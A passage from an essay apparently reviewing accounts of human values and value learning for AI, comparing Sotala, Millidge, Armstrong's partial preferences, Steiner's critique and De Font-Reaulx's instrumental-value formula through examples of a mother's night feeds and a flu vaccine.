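Sotala also distinguishes wanting from liking, which come from separate brain processes. He guesses that the values that matter most involve liking, since wanting something without liking it is closer to a compulsion. The night feeds don't fit this guess well, because the mother wants to do them but doesn't like them. He could answer that she has warm feelings about caring for her child, if not about the feed itself. But then an observer has to know which concept to ask about, and a person with a compulsion might also have warm feelings about some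 description of it.

Sotala acknowledges other gaps in his account: it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and it isn't specific enough to make new predictions. It also doesn't imply that anyone's values are consistent. If a person settles one moral dilemma by letting some of her intuitions weaken, that may change how she settles the next, so the values she ends up with could depend on the order in which she faces the dilemmas.

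In *Computational anatomy of human values*, Millidge puts more weight on language and culture. This explains why a conversation can change someone's values, which would be odd if they were stored in a fixed reward function. He also thinks it explains propaganda: if people keep hearing a policy mentioned alongside things they already approve of, they come to approve of the policy somewhat more.

He calls the account speculative. Love for a baby is hard to explain this way, because other mammals feed their young without having heard anyone praise it. The account is more plausible for values such as free speech. Even for those values, it leaves open whether approval that a propagandist created should count as much as approval that a person reached by thinking.

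If either account is roughly right, a person's values are defined in terms of the categories in her own world model, and other models may use different categories. Sotala gives the example of land ownership. American law once held that a landowner also owned the air above his land to an indefinite height. In 1946, after aeroplanes had come into use, the Supreme Court upheld the view that the air was a public highway. A landowner from an earlier century may have sincerely valued owning his land "all the way up", but nothing in his world model determined how that value applied to a plane at 10,000 metres. Applying it required knowing why he held it, for instance because he wanted quiet and somewhere to build.

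Some people value things that may not exist, such as the approval of a dead grandfather who is watching them. A perfect reading of such a person's reward function would give a number for that approval, but a helper with a world model that doesn't include the grandfather's spirit would find nothing the number applied to. Separating predictions from evaluations, as premise 2 describes, is of limited use here because the evaluations depend on the concepts the person uses to make predictions.

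### If the hypothesis is false

A person whose brain has no separate reward function can still imagine two situations and prefer one. Armstrong defines a *partial preference* as one in which a person's mental model compares situations along one dimension and keeps the rest fixed, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor" or "I don't want to go down that alley, in case someone mugs me". He acknowledges that counting these as preferences is a choice, and this choice is the normative assumption that can't be derived from behaviour. Two people could behave identically and still have different partial preferences, because their mental models could differ.

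Armstrong wants to collect the partial preferences a person has at a given time, including those she would form if asked simple, non-leading questions. He would weight them by how strongly she holds them, extend them to new situations and combine them into one utility function. Preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", would raise or lower the weights of the others.

Suppose the mother's preference for sleeping has a weight of 3 and her preference for feeding the baby herself has a weight of 2. These weights alone favor leaving the feeding to the nurse. But she also wishes that sleep mattered less to her than being there for her child. If that wish halves the weight on sleep, feeding the baby herself outweighs sleep by 2 to 1.5. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, sleep still outweighs feeding by 2.25 to 2. Armstrong admits that some of the choices in his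 method are arbitrary, and hopes that any sensible version would at least avoid disasters.

The most serious difficulty is extending a person's preferences to all possible worlds. A commenter who values positive conscious experiences objected that he couldn't do this, because he couldn't say which physical systems have such experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't do this yet. He places the problem in an earlier stage of his plan, where the symbols in a person's mental model are matched to things in the world. Moving the problem there doesn't solve it, and many of the values people care about most raise the same problem.

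Charlie Steiner, who sympathises with Armstrong's aims, thinks there is less to find. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he likens his view to the "bitter lesson" that general learning methods tend to beat procedures that experts design by hand. In a comment on Armstrong's plan he goes further, arguing that humans are clusters of atoms and have preferences only relative to some simplified model of them. Once designers have chosen a way of modelling people, in his view, an AI has no further set of true preferences to check its answer against, but it can try to model people as they want to be modelled.

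This would explain why so many accounts fit the same person, and it doesn't depend on how the brain works. But wanting to be modelled in a certain way is also a want. If there is no fact about what the mother wants, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about how she wants an AI to describe her. Steiner could say that the process only has to start from a rough model and let her correct it. Different starting models might then lead to different results that she would accept, and his view gives no reason to call any of them a mistake.

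De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic, because he thinks that a few known values reveal many others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from things that nearly everyone values, such as health. In his account, the worth of an outcome is its worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

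V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*), summed over the outcomes *x* that *o* affects.

Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 40 per cent without a vaccine and 10 per cent with one. Vaccination then raises her expected value from −4 to −1, so it is worth 3 to her even if she doesn't value the injection itself. An algorithm that inferred from her clinic visit that she finds vaccination rewarding might send her back every week, whereas one that represented her reasons would predict that she'd lose interest if she found out she was immune.

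The method works best for things people want as a means to something else. It has to take as given the things they want for their own sake, and it can go wrong if the person using it confuses the two. Someone who assumed that the mother feeds her baby only so that the baby gets fed would wrongly predict that she would welcome the nurse.

A bigger objection is that the argument relies on something close to the planning hypothesis. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience gives "overwhelming empirical support" to the idea that the brain computes expected values over a common currency, yet the experiments on habits, pruning and incentive learning show how often people and animals fail to connect what they want with what would bring it about. He can make the weaker claim that people's values are mostly consistent when they reflect on them, which is all the scorpion example requires. But the inferences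 then describe what a person would value if she reasoned well, which may differ from what she values now. De Font-Reaulx leaves a version of this problem open, since he doesn't say whether an AI should help someone to smoke if she values smoking only because she falsely believes that it hardly affects her health.
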